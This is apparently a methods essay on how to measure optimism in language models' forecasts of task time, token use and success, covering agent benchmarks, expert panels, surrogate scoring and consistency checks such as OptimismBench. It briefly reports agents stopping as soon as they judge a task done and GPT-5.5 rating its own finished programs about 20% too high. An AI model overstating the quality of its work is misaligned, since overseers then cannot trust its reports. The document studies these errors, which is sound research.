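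All three models had the same median forecast, so Sol looks the most pessimistic largely because it finishes soonest. Dividing each model's forecasts by a constant would remove most of Sol's error but less of the others'. Dividing Astra's forecasts by 1.4 and Fable's by 1.3 would remove their average bias, but their typical error would still be at least a factor of two.

These ratios depend heavily on the choice of tasks. A preliminary version of the suite, scored only on successful runs, gave ratios of 9.9 for Sol and 3.1 for Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1. Sol's threefold overestimate therefore can't be used to correct its forecasts on tasks in general.

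### The compression exponent

The last row of the table measures how strongly forecasts respond to differences in run time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fit this line to the logarithms of both:

log(forecast) = α + β × log(run time) + error

The slope β is the compression exponent. If β is 1, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as long on average. If β is 0, the forecasts don't change with run time. The three current agents have exponents near 1.

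Two older agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had much lower exponents (0.24 and 0.19) in a preliminary study where they had to rebuild programs without seeing the original code. Both tended to guess about an hour and a half whatever the task. Opus forecast 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes and took 17.5. Opus's average forecast was nearly right only because its runs happened to last about as long as its usual guess.

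With an exponent of 0.24, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast only 1.7 times as long. The Opus runs lasted between 10 and 177 minutes. A forecaster with the same exponent who was exactly right about an 85-minute run would predict 51 minutes for the shortest run and 101 for the longest. The first forecast would be five times too long, and the second more than an hour too short. (The agents gave their forecasts and did the work in the same session, so the forecasts may also have influenced the run times.)

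A low exponent doesn't by itself mean that forecasts are biased. Suppose that runs with the same forecast average that forecast on the logarithmic scale. The exponent then equals the share of the variation in log run times that the forecasts explain, so forecasts that explain only a quarter of it would have an exponent of 0.25 and still be calibrated. An evaluator therefore needs both the average ratio, which measures bias, and the exponent, which shows whether the forecasts distinguish short tasks from long ones.

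### Why one optimism score would mislead

By the definition used for plan estimates, agents are mostly optimistic about success and tokens but pessimistic about minutes. Most of this evidence comes from different models on different tasks, which could account for part of the contrast. But GPT-5.5 made both errors in the preliminary program-building study. It forecast about four times the minutes it needed, and afterwards rated its finished programs about 20% too high. By contrast, the newer Claude Opus 5 mostly rated its work too low when asked in a separate turn.

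The most likely explanation is that models base their forecasts of run time on how long people take. Garikaparthi argues that training text contains many examples of how long tasks take people, but the prompt doesn't include how fast the model generates text. If a tool takes a programmer an afternoon and an agent five minutes, a forecast of half an hour accounts for only part of the agent's speed. Models do expect to be faster than people. In another preliminary AgentTime test, Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as it would, and Sol estimated about three times as long.

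Human experience is less useful for predicting token use. Bai and colleagues found that experts' estimates of how long a professional would need for a software task were only weakly related to the number of tokens agents used. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Repeated reading may explain part of why models underestimate token use, but not all of it, because Lin and colleagues counted only new tokens and models still predicted too few.

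Agents may also stop too soon. An agent that expects to check its work thoroughly but then submits its first version would overestimate both how long it would take and its chance of success. In AgentTime, Sol tended to stop as soon as it considered a task finished. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for 60. But stopping early probably explains only a small part of the pattern. The longest requested time was usually 16 times the shortest, yet the score was the same at both for nearly two-thirds of tasks.

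A single optimism score would hide differences between a model's forecasts of success, token use and time. Suppose a model forecasts an 85% success rate, 2 million tokens and 15 minutes per task, but the agent succeeds on 60% of tasks, uses 3 million tokens and takes 6 minutes. A debiasing prompt changes the forecasts to 70%, 3 million tokens and 30 minutes. The success and token forecasts are now closer to the results, but the time forecast has gone from 2.5 times the actual time to five times. Whether the prompt improves a combined score depends on how the evaluator weights the three forecasts.

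The larger danger is that an evaluator tests only run time and applies the result to human work. A prompt that lengthens every schedule would fail that test, but it might be right for the hairdressers' app, because people will do much of that work.

### From short tasks to a six-month project

To apply these results to a six-month project, an evaluator has to assume that the model's errors stay similar as tasks get longer. The evidence on this is mixed. OLMo3-7B estimated 1.79 times the actual duration for easy tasks but only 0.39 times for very hard ones, although none of the tasks took longer than 90 seconds. Claude also overestimated the time for short software tickets and underestimated it for long ones. By contrast, AgentTime's exponents near 1 suggest that the ratio of forecast to run time changes little over the task lengths it covers.

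Even a small departure from 1 becomes important over a long enough range. Fable's forecasts were 1.3 times too long on average, with a median run of 13 minutes. Twelve weeks is about 9,300 times as long as that. If its exponent of 0.89 held over the whole range, the ratio would fall to

1.3 × 9,300^(0.89 − 1) ≈ 0.5

so Fable would predict six weeks for a twelve-week project. The same calculation for Astra, with its exponent of 1.12, gives a forecast more than four times too long. Neither number is a serious prediction. They show that results from short tasks can't establish even the direction of the error at twelve weeks. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko set more than 8.3 hours of work for only four of their 222 tasks.

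Nearly all these tests leave out delays caused by other people. An agent working alone on a test machine doesn't have to wait for the app store's review or for a founder to return from holiday and approve its designs. It also succeeds when its work passes a test, whereas the app needs 200 paying customers. The warehouse simulation is the closest to a business plan, since its agent manages money and stock for 24 weeks. Models were too optimistic there as well, but the 24 weeks pass in only 12 turns, and the simulation's rules determine what can go wrong.

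The results also concern a model's estimates of its own work. The 88% forecasts for the terminal task showed that the same estimate can be accurate for one agent and not for another, and a founder differs from an agent much more than two agents differ from each other. A prompt that reminds a model of its past failures might correct its estimates of its own work without changing its estimates for people. To check this, an evaluator can ask for two estimates of the same task, one for the agent and one for a human professional, and see whether the prompt changes both.

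Fast feedback also makes it easy to tune a prompt too closely to the test tasks. With hundreds of results in a day, an evaluator can adjust the prompt until its estimates match the success rate of those tasks, which may be far from the success rate of real plans. Lin and colleagues trained small models to estimate budgets in one environment and tested them in another. When moved between the box puzzle and the search questions, the models kept only 17% to 36% of the score they had earned where they trained. A prompt tuned on short tasks may also transfer poorly, so it needs separate evidence before anyone relies on it for a company's schedule.

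An evaluator can collect some of that evidence by comparing the plain and debiasing prompts on similar tasks of ten minutes, one hour and eight hours. If the debiasing prompt's advantage shrinks as the tasks get longer, there is little reason to expect any advantage on a six-month project. The evaluator can also include tasks that depend on other people, such as building a booking page whose design a salon owner must approve before the agent can continue. The model would forecast the calendar time, including the wait, and the evaluator would have the result within days. None of the tests above includes such a wait, although waiting for other people is one of the main ways a company's project differs from an agent's task.

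## Expert panels

An evaluator can ask people who have launched small apps to judge a model's plan for a hairdressers' app, and use their judgement in place of the missing outcome. These experts know about delays that agent tests leave out, such as a founder taking ten days to approve a design. Nobody has to carry out the plan, so a panel can assess even a two-year project within a week. But the experts are also forecasting, and their forecasts may be wrong in the same direction as the model's.

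### Designing the panel

The evaluator can remove the model's figures from the plan and ask the experts for their own, such as the median duration and the probability of 200 paying customers within three months of launch. The evaluator then measures how far the model's figures are from the panel's. The experts can't anchor on figures they haven't seen, and the evaluator can reuse their answers to score any number of debiasing prompts on the same plan. This method is safer than asking the experts to rate how realistic the plan is from 1 to 10. Those ratings are hard to use because a rater who believes that all plans are too optimistic will give a higher rating to any plan with longer durations, including one that allows a year for twelve weeks of work.

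If a prompt also rewrites the plan, the panel has to judge each version without knowing which prompt produced it. Deleting the prompt's name isn't enough, because a premortem leaves a list of possible failures in the plan, which reveals the method. The evaluator should therefore put all versions into the same format. Each expert should also see only one version of a plan, because someone who sees two will notice what changed and guess why.

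For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) used a review form for research projects that an evaluator could adapt. The form describes at least six of the points on each ten-point scale in words and requires a written reason for each score. Reviewers also state how well they know the topic and how confident they are, and promise not to use AI tools. Four or five people reviewed each project. Each review cost $50 and took 52.5 minutes on average. At those rates, five reviews of each of 100 plans would cost $25,000 and take about 440 hours.

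The experts should write down their estimates before they talk to each other. In a Delphi process, an organiser then sends everyone the anonymous answers with the reasons behind them, and each expert may revise. After two or three rounds, the organiser takes the median. *ForecastBench* (2024) describes a similar sequence, in which 39 superforecasters each answered 20 questions alone and then, about halfway through a nine-day period, could read and discuss each other's forecasts and reasons. Discussion can help a lot if one expert remembers a task the others forgot, such as transferring salons' old bookings. It can also spread the opinion of whoever argues best, so the evaluator should keep the first-round answers and check whether the revisions followed new information.

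### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose apps like the hairdressers' one take a median of 20 weeks. Five experts, working alone, estimate 13, 14, 14, 14 and 15 weeks. They agree closely, but all of them have pictured the programming and none has allowed for the weeks when the developer waits for the founders. The evaluator uses their average of 14 weeks to compare a plain prompt with two debiasing prompts:

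| | Model's estimate | Distance from the panel | Distance from the true median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 12 weeks | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Debiasing prompt A | 14 weeks | 0 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Debiasing prompt B | 19 weeks | 5 weeks | 1 week |

The panel ranks the best prompt last, behind no debiasing at all.

More experts wouldn't help. If each expert's error consists of a shared part b and a personal part with standard deviation s, and the personal parts are independent, then the average of n experts has

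expected squared error = b² + s² / n

If experts share an error of 6 weeks and their independent personal errors have a standard deviation of 3 weeks, the expected squared error of their average estimate is 45 square weeks for one expert, 37.8 for five and 36.1 for a hundred. Averaging reduces the personal errors but leaves the shared one unchanged. Statistics of agreement between raters measure only the personal errors, so high agreement is compatible with a shared error of any size.

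The evaluator also can't assume which direction a panel's shared error will take. Observers in Buehler's laboratory study overestimated how long students would take, while traders on Manifold were too optimistic about other people's goals.

### When someone checked the experts

The clearest case of a shared error comes from a METR trial. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours each. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use the tools on it. Outside experts with detailed information about the study forecast the overall effect. Most of these experts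 could earn up to $50 for accuracy, and about a third could earn up to $100.

| | Effect of AI tools on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

Every group's average forecast was a large time saving, but the tools made the work slower. An evaluator who had used any of these groups to check a plan that relied on AI tools would have approved a schedule that was much too short.

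The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times on tasks with AI and 0.59 on tasks without it. But they were wrong about how much the tools would change those times. A panel could likewise rank ten plans in roughly the right order and still misjudge the effect of something all ten share, such as reliance on a new technology.

Even after doing the work themselves, the developers wrongly believed that AI had saved them time. So if a company never logged its hours, asking the team later may not show whether it made the planned savings.

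The 19% applies to tools from early 2025 and to developers who knew large, mature projects very well, and later data haven't produced a reliable newer figure. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%). METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI saves the most time. Lower pay ($50 an hour, down from $150) may have made this worse, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble recording their time. METR thinks developers probably gain more from AI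 now than in early 2025, but it can't say how much. The experts' 38% could be closer to the truth for today's tools, but these data aren't reliable enough to show whether it is.

Si and colleagues tested judgements of plans more directly. In an earlier study, experts had rated proposals for research on language models without knowing whether a person or an AI agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written them. Si and colleagues then had 43 researchers each carry out one proposal, which took 103 hours on average. A new group of 58 reviewers rated the finished projects, again without knowing who had the idea. Both sets of ratings used scales from 1 to 10:

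| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, 24 AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 | −1.9 |
| Effectiveness, 19 human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 | −0.1 |
| Overall, 24 AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 | −2.0 |
| Overall, 19 human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 | −0.6 |

If the later ratings are right, the experts were realistic about how well the human ideas would work and far too optimistic about the AI ones. Measuring a panel's bias on human plans and subtracting it from its ratings of a model's plans may therefore not work. Here, that method would have corrected the effectiveness ratings by about 0.1 points, when they needed a correction of 1.9.

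The early ratings were also weak predictors of which ideas would do better. Their correlation with the later effectiveness ratings was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ones. With so few ideas, the true correlations could be much higher (up to about 0.5 for the AI ideas), and the later ratings are the opinions of a few reviewers, whose individual errors weaken any correlation. An experiment's measured results would have been a more reliable check than a second panel's ratings.

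The reviewers' comments suggest that the early ratings were optimistic because many reviewers assumed the ideas would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". That assumption excludes the main risk, much like estimating a schedule "if there are no major problems". Reviewers who saw the results also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which the first group had rarely mentioned. The wording recommended earlier for success questions rules out this assumption.

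Experts have done better at predicting whether published findings hold up. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) summarises four projects in which researchers bet on whether 104 studies in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate, that is, whether a repeat would find a significant effect in the same direction. The markets predicted 73% of the results correctly, and average survey answers were somewhat less accurate. Between 39% and 62% of studies replicate in projects of this kind, so always betting on the more common result would be right at most about 62% of the time. But these experts could see the original study's data and statistics, whereas a panel judging an app's launch plan has no earlier launch of that app to look at.

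### Scoring against an imperfect panel

An expert panel's verdicts can still give fair scores if the evaluator knows how often the panel is wrong. Suppose a panel predicts "success" or "failure" for each of 100 plans, 40 of which would succeed. It wrongly rejects 10% of the plans that would succeed and wrongly passes 40% of those that would fail. It therefore passes 36 of the 40 plans that would succeed and 24 of the 60 that would fail, so it predicts 60 successes instead of 40.

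Scoring a model directly against the panel's verdicts favours optimism. Against actual outcomes, a model that gives every plan a 60% chance has a Brier score of 0.28, and one that gives every plan 40% has the better score of 0.24. Against the panel's verdicts, the first model scores 0.24 and the second 0.28.

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, correct for this. Let a be the share of failing plans that the panel passes, and b the share of succeeding plans that it rejects. S₁ is the Brier score that the forecast would get if the plan succeeded, and S₀ the score if it failed. The surrogate score is

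if the panel says success: [(1 − a) × S₁ − b × S₀] / (1 − a − b)

if the panel says failure: [(1 − b) × S₀ − a × S₁] / (1 − a − b)

Take a forecast of 0.8, for which S₁ = 0.04 and S₀ = 0.64. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, the scores are

panel says success: (0.6 × 0.04 − 0.1 × 0.64) / 0.5 = −0.08

panel says failure: (0.9 × 0.64 − 0.4 × 0.04) / 0.5 = 1.12

Brier scores must lie between 0 and 1, so these numbers are meaningful only on average, not for a single plan. If the plan would succeed, the panel says "success" 90% of the time, and the expected score is 0.9 × (−0.08) + 0.1 × 1.12 = 0.04. If it would fail, the panel says "success" 40% of the time, and the expected score is 0.4 × (−0.08) + 0.6 × 1.12 = 0.64. Both match the true Brier scores. For the two models above, the correction gives 0.28 and 0.24, which restores the right order.

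The correction makes the scores noisier. The gap between the two possible scores grows from 0.60 to 1.20, because the formula divides by 1 − a − b, which is 0.5 here. To compare the two models as precisely as with real outcomes, the evaluator would need four times as many plans. A panel with a = b = 0.45 would widen the gap tenfold. If a and b add up to 1, the verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

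Liu and colleagues used surrogate scores in SCORE, a US defence research programme set up to produce confidence ratings for about 3,000 social science papers. The programme could test only about 250 claims, so participants needed some other reward for careful forecasts on the rest.

### The missing error rates

The formula uses the panel's error rates, a and b, which nobody knows for plans that haven't been carried out. A wrong guess can undo the correction. If the evaluator assumes that both rates are 10%, the 60% model gets 0.235 and the 40% model gets 0.285, so the optimistic model again gets the better score. The panel passed 60 of 100 plans, which implies 40 real successes if the error rates are 40% and 10%, but about 63 if both are 10%. The assumed error rates therefore determine the estimated success rate, which the evaluator would need the outcomes to know.

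Testing a panel on finished projects can give its error rates, but the panel may err differently on a model's new plans, as the reviewers in Si and colleagues' study did on AI ideas. Experts may also remember how a past project ended, which would make them look more accurate than they are.

Liu and Chen propose estimating the error rates from how often raters agree. Suppose three experts with the error rates above each judge all 100 plans, and their errors are independent. Each expert passes 60% of the plans, any two both pass 42%, and all three pass 33%. These three figures are enough to recover the 40% and 10% error rates if we also know that fewer than half of the plans succeed. On seven sets of human judgements with known answers, the resulting scores ranked the reports much as true scores did.

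The method depends on the experts making errors independently. Suppose instead that all three overlook the same problem, and so pass the same 24 failing plans and reject the same 4 good ones. Each expert then passes 60% of the plans, and all three pass the same ones. An evaluator who accepts the panel's verdict that most plans succeed would calculate error rates of zero, because a shared bias produces the same pattern of agreement as perfect accuracy.

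### Paying experts to predict each other

Other methods use the experts' answers to reward effort and honesty. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a method, also called reciprocal scoring, for questions without a checkable answer. The organiser splits forecasters into two groups and pays each person for coming close to the other group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and get near the truth, they do best by working hard too. Karger and colleagues had forecasters estimate deaths from COVID-19 with and without a policy, assuming that the government introduced it at once. Similar questions can be asked about a plan that hasn't been carried out. For example, a panel could estimate a launch date with and without online payments.

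Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people recruited online completed ten forecasting tasks. They were randomly assigned to be paid for true accuracy, paid by reciprocal scoring, or given no reward for accuracy. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. But as Lehmann points out, the reciprocal group had to predict the forecasts of superforecasters, whom the organisers had scored against real outcomes. Real outcomes therefore still influenced the reciprocal scores indirectly. In the COVID-19 study, two teams of skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates for 13 policies and reached similar estimates, but no outcome exists that could show whether they were right.

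Peer prediction is a wider family of methods that pay experts according to how their answers relate to other people's. The results there are mixed:

- In an experiment by Gao and colleagues that Lehmann describes, players soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than true ones, and people on a flat fee were more honest. The game was simple and repeated many times, which made this easy.
- Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, used simulations and real data from students who graded each other's work. Most of the payment rules were no better than simple baselines at measuring who had graded well, and the rules that measured best were easy to exploit.
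- Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, had more success with 14 sets of human forecasts. They used peer scores to pick out the best forecasters on each question, and combining only those people's forecasts gave more accurate results than four existing methods.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and calls the evidence for them "sparse and weak". The most reliable improvement came from simply telling people that honest answers would earn them the most.

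None of these methods removes a bias that everyone shares. Reciprocal scoring pays only for the distance between an expert's answer and the other group's median. If every expert in both groups underestimates by six weeks, the distances and payments stay the same. If one expert knows better and expects the hairdressers' app to take 20 weeks, but thinks the other group's median will be 14, she earns the most by saying 14. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem, with the example of a forecaster who thinks the others are too optimistic about pandemics, and recommend using forecasters with strong track records. That works if such forecasters exist, but nobody has had time to build up much of a track record on plans written by language models.

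Wang and colleagues' result is consistent with this. Peer scores can identify the more careful members of a panel when the panel is roughly right on average, but they can't show whether that condition holds.

### Language models as panel members

Adding models to a panel is cheap, but they may share errors with each other and with the model that wrote the plan. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each of 7,524 changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The three models ranked the changes almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 between the logarithms of their estimates. The hours themselves differed much more, and for the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI had no true durations to compare the estimates with. It warns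 that they are imperfect and give only an upper bound on the time AI saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. Even the similar rankings may partly reflect similar training. In the earlier bug-finding experiment, three models usually made the same prediction about whether a task would succeed, and most of those shared predictions were wrong. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that models' quality as judges varies widely between tasks, so their judgments need checking against human ratings, although for plan estimates that check could only show that the models' estimates match people's.

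### Carrying out a random sample

Measuring a panel's error rates on the plans that matter requires carrying out some of them. The evaluator should choose these at random after the experts have answered, so that the experts can't put more effort into the plans that will be carried out. Suppose a company carries out 20 of 200 plans, 12 of them fail, and the panel had passed 5 of the 12. The estimated share of failing plans that the panel passes is 42%, but the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 72%. A surrogate score based on that estimate could rank two debiasing prompts in the wrong order. Using plans that take two or three weeks would make a larger sample practical, although the panel may be better at judging short plans than six-month projects.

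## Internal consistency checks

An evaluator can compare a model's answers with each other in minutes, while carrying out a sample of plans takes weeks and an expert panel costs thousands of dollars. Suppose a model gives the hairdressers' app a 60% chance of launching within twelve weeks and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance of launching within sixteen. Every launch within twelve weeks is also a launch within sixteen, so the two figures can't both be right.

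Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed consistency checks for questions whose answers nobody knows. They point out that when answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. If two probability estimates conflict, one may be too high or the other too low, so the contradiction alone doesn't reveal optimism.

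Passing a check proves even less, because consistent estimates can still be wrong. A model that gives a plan a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure is consistent, even if nine in ten such plans fail. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything also passes several checks, as Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues note in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). Inconsistent models can also be very good at their task. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela, a chess program that plays better than any human, and found positions where rotating or mirroring the board changed its estimated chance of winning by up to 69%, even though the positions were equivalent.

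### OptimismBench

OptimismBench applies a consistency check directly to optimism. Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios, ten each about academic, business, everyday, health, policy and project matters. In one, a clothing shop with no experience of online trading considers selling online. Each model estimated the probability of the good outcome and, separately, the probability that it would not happen. The scenarios are invented and include no base rates, so they have no correct answers. The score, called Skew, compares the stated chance of success with the chance implied by the answer about failure:

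Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

If a model estimates a 60% chance of success and a 50% chance of failure, the failure answer implies a 50% chance of success, so the Skew is +10. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. By this definition, 14 of the 16 models were optimistic, with average scores from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), were pessimistic. GPT-5.4 scored +10.0 overall and +13.7 on the project scenarios, which most resemble business plans.

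Fifteen control items included the base rate, such as a graduate programme's 25% acceptance rate. Every model repeated the given rate, and the average offset was zero. This shows that the models can report a probability and subtract it from 100, so the positive scores aren't simply arithmetic errors. The models may still fail to find or use the right base rate when a plan doesn't mention one.

Cho and Koshiyama also tried a debiasing prompt on GPT-5.4. They warned the model that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and told it to correct for this. The mean estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%, a drop of only 3.6 percentage points before rounding. By comparison, adding one encouraging sentence to a scenario raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, and one discouraging sentence lowered them by 7 to 10.

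In a comparison of 17 models asked questions in six languages, Skew scores varied 4.7 times as much between models as between languages. Training after the initial text-prediction stage also changed the scores. The chat version scored 6 to 16 points lower than the base version in all five pairs of Qwen models, but 15 to 41 points higher in all four pairs of Llama models. Skew therefore measures a stable feature of a model's answers, which may not be optimism.

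### What Skew measures

The formula simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so the result depends only on the sum of the two answers. The last column below averages the stated chance of success with the chance implied by the failure answer, 100 − P(failure).

| P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | +20 | 60% |
| 50% | 70% | +20 | 40% |
| 70% | 15% | −15 | 77.5% |
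| 90% | 10% | 0 | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 0 | 10% |

Answers of 70% for success and 50% for failure are more hopeful than the reverse, but both pairs score +20, so the total can't distinguish hopeful answers from a tendency to give high numbers. The paper's abstract uses answers of 70% and 15% to illustrate a distortion in a model's assessment of a startup. The formula classes them as pessimistic, although this model gives the startup the second-best chances in the table. Similarly, in the appendix, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of not passing, and Cho and Koshiyama call this pair pessimistic because it scores −8.

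Skew matters if an evaluator asks only about success or only about failure. Suppose a model's stated chances of success and failure total 110%. Its stated chance of success is 5 points above the average of that figure and the chance of success implied by its answer about failure. An evaluator who asks only about failure gets an implied chance of success 5 points below that average. To tell whether the average itself is too high, the evaluator needs to know how many such plans succeed, which can't be learned by comparing the model's answers.

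Cho and Koshiyama partly address this by splitting Skew into two components, the distance of the average success estimate from 50% and the distance of the average failure estimate from 50%. If success is above 50% and failure below it, they call the pattern classical optimism. If both are above 50%, they call it compound overclaim. They report the components for six models, from a smaller set of runs. Adding 50 to each gives these averages:

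| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

None of the six shows classical optimism. Haiku and Gemini Pro count as optimistic and Sonnet as pessimistic, yet all three rate success about equally likely. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini's score comes from "joint inflation rather than directional optimism", but still count the model among the 14 optimistic ones.

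The components can therefore separate overclaiming from a preference for good outcomes, but they can't establish optimism either, because 50% isn't the true success rate. If 70% of students like the one in the scenario pass, an estimate of 60% is too low even though it is above 50%. Cho and Koshiyama call Sonnet's failure estimates nearly accurate because they average 48.9%, but the scenarios have no outcomes to confirm this.

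The paired design does not separate optimism from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes, although they state that it does. A model that agrees with both "passes" and "does not pass" gives two high numbers and gets a positive Skew. To test whether the models were trying to please, they replaced the stranger in the scenario with "you", meaning the model itself, or with a close friend who asks the model for advice. Scores moved by less than two points, but a model that agrees with every statement would do so whoever the statement is about. A better control would use pairs in which neither outcome is good or bad, such as whether a company's new logo will be mainly blue. If those answers also total 110%, the model tends to give high numbers in general.

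Skew has a more serious flaw as a test of debiasing prompts, because it can miss a drop in optimism. Suppose a prompt changes a model's answers from 70% success and 40% failure to 60% and 50%. The model has become 10 points less hopeful on both questions, but its Skew is still +10. The result of the warning prompt is hard to interpret for the same reason. Cho and Koshiyama write that the fall of 3.6 points removes about a third of GPT-5.4's Skew, but they don't report the Skew after the warning. If the success estimates fell by 3.6 points and the failure estimates didn't change, Skew would fall from 10.0 to 6.4. If both fell by 3.6 points, it would fall to 2.8. If the failure estimates rose by the same amount as the success estimates fell, it wouldn't change.

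The same problem affects a small pilot in which seven models rated how strongly they recommended acting and not acting. Six of the seven had negative scores, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as caution. But a model that rates acting at 30 and not acting at 20 scores −50 even though it recommends acting more strongly.

### Ten steps and one probability

Plans allow other checks because a model can estimate both each step's chance of success and the whole plan's. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a stated 95% chance of success, and the plan succeeds exactly when all ten steps do. The chance that at least one step fails is at most 10 × 5% = 50%, so the plan has at least a 50% chance of success. Its chance can't exceed 95%, because the plan can't be more likely to succeed than any single step. Paleka and colleagues use the two-event version of these limits to check forecasts of "A and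 B".

| How the failures are related | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
|---|---|
| No two steps ever fail together | 50% |
| The steps are independent | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% |
| All the steps fail together or none does | 95% |

A stated 85% chance that the whole plan succeeds is consistent with ten step estimates of 95%. Multiplying the ten figures gives only 60%, but that assumes the steps fail independently, so the gap alone doesn't show that the 85% is optimistic. On average, 0.5 steps fail per plan (10 × 0.05). If only 15% of plans have any failure, those plans must average 0.5 / 0.15 ≈ 3.3 failed steps, compared with about 1.2 if the steps were independent. That is plausible if the main risk is that the only developer leaves, but not if the risks are unrelated, such as a slow app store review, a faulty payment form and a designer's holiday.

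A stricter check is to ask the model for the chance that each step succeeds if all the earlier ones have succeeded. The product of these conditional probabilities is exactly the chance that the whole plan succeeds, even if the steps depend on each other. If the model again answers 95% for all ten steps, its answers imply about 60% for the plan, which contradicts its overall estimate of 85%. With the first step at 95%, the other nine would have to average about 98.8% to give 85%.

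These checks can also catch excessive pessimism. If a debiasing prompt lowers the plan's overall chance to 40% but leaves every step at 95%, the new estimate is below the 50% limit. The limits apply only if the steps cover everything that success requires. If the plan also needs 200 paying customers and no step includes finding them, 40% may be reasonable.

### Adding up skewed durations

Adding durations can make a plan optimistic even if the estimate for each step is fair. Suppose a plan has five consecutive steps, each with the same lopsided distribution as the payment project described earlier, with a median of 10 weeks and a mean of 12. The expected total is the sum of the means, 5 × 12 = 60 weeks, whether or not delays in one step are related to delays in another. A model that adds the medians instead gets 50 weeks.

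A project's median duration generally isn't the sum of its steps' medians. In the five-step project, the step medians add up to 50 weeks, but if the steps are independent, the median total is about 57 weeks and the chance of finishing by week 50 is only about one in three. A step that goes well might finish four weeks early, while one that goes badly can finish fifteen weeks late, so the delays outweigh the time saved. The median total is exactly 50 weeks only if all five steps run long or short together.

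A stated total of 50 weeks therefore contradicts steps with means of 12 weeks if the model was asked for an expected duration. If it was asked for a median, the total is consistent with the steps, but only if their delays are closely linked. Steps that run in parallel cause a similar error. If two independent steps start together and must both finish before work can continue, the median wait is about 14 weeks, although each step alone has a median of 10.

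Unlike the comparison of success and failure, this check can show the direction of an error. If the step estimates are right, an expected total of 50 weeks is 10 weeks too low. But if the model has overestimated every step, as models often do for short tasks, the 50-week total may be correct by accident.

### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

Consistency would still be a useful proxy if consistent models tended to be accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with eight language models from 2024, some with and some without step-by-step reasoning. They used 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 written from news articles, all with known answers. From these they built groups of related questions for ten checks and asked each question separately. They used two measures of how badly the answers contradicted each other, one based on the profit a bettor could guarantee and one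 based on a statistical test. The table gives each measure's correlation with the Brier score. A positive correlation means more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite total 100% | 0.60 and 0.67 | −0.36 and −0.13 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 and 0.61 | 0.13 and 0.24 |
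| P(A) × P(B if A) equals P(A and B) | 0.92 and 0.87 | 0.71 and 0.69 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 and 0.85 | 0.49 and 0.66 |

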